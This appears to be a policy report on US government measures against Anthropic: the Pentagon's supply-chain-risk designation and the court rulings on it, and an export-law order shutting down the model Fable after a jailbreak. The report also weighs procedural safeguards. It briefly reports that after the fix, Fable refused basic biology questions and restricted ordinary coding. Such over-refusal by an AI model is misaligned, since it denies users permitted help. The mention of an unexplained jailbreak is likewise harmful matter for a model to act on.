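The Pentagon first argued that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation. Judge Rita Lin in California found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems, and the government stopped relying on that argument. The appeals court relied instead on the risk that Anthropic could build its own limits into each new version it trains. It also noted officials' concern that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to that use.

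Lin also doubted that officials believed their own warning. The day after the designation, the official who had written the risk assessment emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the appeals court's ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work. Lin's ruling set aside the other designation and Hegseth's wider ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

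Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear its case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026) says in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed several rulings that favoured the government since 2018.

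Everyone agrees that the Pentagon may buy from someone else, but not on how much further it can go. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would have cost it billions of dollars of revenue in 2026. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in the appeals court, warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. The trade group CCIA, which had filed a brief supporting Anthropic, made a similar criticism in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). If Henderson and CCIA are right, the Pentagon can punish a developer for openly keeping a safety limit, using a power that Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military systems.

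### Why one government did both

The Trump administration left the TikTok law unenforced for a year even though the Supreme Court had upheld it, but had Anthropic's Fable shut down within a day on a legal theory that no court had tested. Urgency may explain part of the difference, since officials feared that hackers could use Fable immediately. The seriousness of the breach does not explain it, because TikTok's suppliers were defying an act of Congress, whereas nobody had accused Anthropic of breaking a published rule.

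Politics probably mattered too. TikTok had a huge audience and the president's goodwill, while Anthropic had been fighting the administration since February. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) blamed the June order partly on personality clashes, and reported that a source familiar with the administration's thinking said the solution might be an "attitude fix". This does not prove spite, and officials were working with Anthropic on Mythos before the order. But when a few officials decide whether to use a severe power, they can be too lenient with one company and too harsh with another.

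### Speech and lawful users

Blocking a service or withdrawing a model also stops people from saying and reading lawful things. American courts sometimes allow this. The Supreme Court upheld the TikTok law because Congress was trying to keep Americans' data from the Chinese government, a purpose that did not depend on what users said. A law that banned an app for its users' opinions would face a much stricter test. Masnick argues that the ruling taught officials they only have to say "national security" to ban a technology.

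The law is less settled on whether a model's answers count as protected speech. The company that sued over the June order argues that Fable's answers are "informational materials", which American sanctions law protects from government controls. But the Commerce Department acted under export law, which has no identical protection, so the argument may fail.

Retaliation is a more immediate danger for AI regulation. A developer that needs a regulator's approval has reason not to criticise it, even if the regulator never threatens anyone. All three main AI bills before Congress would put the new regulator in the Commerce Department, whose secretary signed the June letter. An independent commission whose members serve fixed terms would be harder for a president to direct, though probably slower to act.

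Severe measures also hurt people who have done nothing wrong. The June order applied only to foreigners, but Americans lost Fable too, including security researchers who were using it to find and fix flaws. Businesses that had built Fable into their software had their service interrupted on a Friday evening.

Some of the harm outlasted the order. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that Anthropic added safeguards that sent more cybersecurity requests to an older model, and that users complained that Fable now also refused basic biology questions and restricted ordinary coding. It calls for a predictable process and discloses that Andrew Ng, one of the people behind the article, sits on Amazon's board.

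### What safeguards would have changed

People who fear abuse usually want the government to give written grounds, obtain a court's approval, choose a proportionate measure, set a time limit, warn users and state its conditions for lifting the order. The table shows the estimated effect each requirement would have had in Anthropic's two disputes.

| Safeguard | June order on Fable and Mythos | Pentagon designation | Likely delay |
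|---|---|---|---|
| Written grounds | Anthropic could have answered the technical claims before the shutdown | Anthropic could have corrected the mistake about remote control | Hours, if the evidence is ready |
| A court's approval | Possibly a narrower order, or none under export law | Uncertain, since two courts disagreed | Days |
| Proportionality | Perhaps limits on cybersecurity requests only | Perhaps just an end to the contract | Hours to days |
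| Time limit | Little, unless it was shorter than 18 days | The Pentagon would have had to justify renewing the ban | None at the start |
| Notice to users | Businesses could have prepared to switch models | Little, since agencies had up to six months to stop using Claude | As long as the notice period |
| Conditions for lifting the order | Anthropic could have started on the required changes at once | Little, because Anthropic knew the demand and rejected it | None at the start |

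Waiting for a court's approval would cause the longest delay. Fable had been public for three days when the government acted, so a two-day hearing would have extended the danger to five days. If the government shut the model down first and a judge rejected the order two days later, users would lose two days of service instead of 18.

Even a prompt hearing helps only if the judge examines the evidence. In April the appeals court refused to suspend the Pentagon's designation while it considered the case. It weighed financial harm to one company against the danger of judges managing how the military obtained AI during a war. Under that approach, a court would approve most orders that officials described as urgent. A law could instead require judges to check, for example, whether the government has tested the model and whether a smaller restriction would work.

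The law already required proportionality in the Pentagon case. Before using Section 3252, Hegseth had to determine that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available. He signed a statement saying so, but Lin found nothing in the record to show which measures the Pentagon had considered. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. A law could require officials to list the alternatives and explain why each would fail. This would take a few hours and give a court something to review.

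It is harder to know whether a narrower order would have been enough in June. Anthropic eventually fixed the jailbreak by blocking more cybersecurity requests, so an order to refuse such requests until the new safeguards were ready might have removed most of the danger from it. But if officials mainly feared Chinese access to Mythos, changing Fable would not have helped. If Amodei refused to fix the jailbreak, as Sacks said, the government would also have needed a harsher measure in reserve.

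In an emergency, warning users in advance also tells attackers how long they have left. The government could instead wait until the shutdown to tell users what had happened and when it would next review the order. For a slower danger, such as TikTok's data collection, giving months of notice does little harm.

Stating the conditions for lifting an order takes almost no time and could shorten the shutdown. Six days after the June order, members of Congress were still asking what Anthropic had to do. Publishing the conditions would also limit what officials could demand. Anthropic's commitments to the government covered future models as well as the jailbreak that had prompted the order, and a company whose main product is offline would find it hard to refuse extra demands.

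None of these safeguards helps when a government will not act. The TikTok law had published grounds, a deadline and the Supreme Court's approval, but only the attorney general could enforce it. Congress could have let other people ask a court to enforce the law, as the Clean Air Act let the NAACP sue xAI over its turbines when the government would not. But rivals and campaigners could then also take a developer to court over trivial breaches. A milder remedy is to make a regulator publish its reasons whenever it finds a serious breach and decides not to use its strongest measures. This would not force the regulator to act, but it would make favouritism easier to see.
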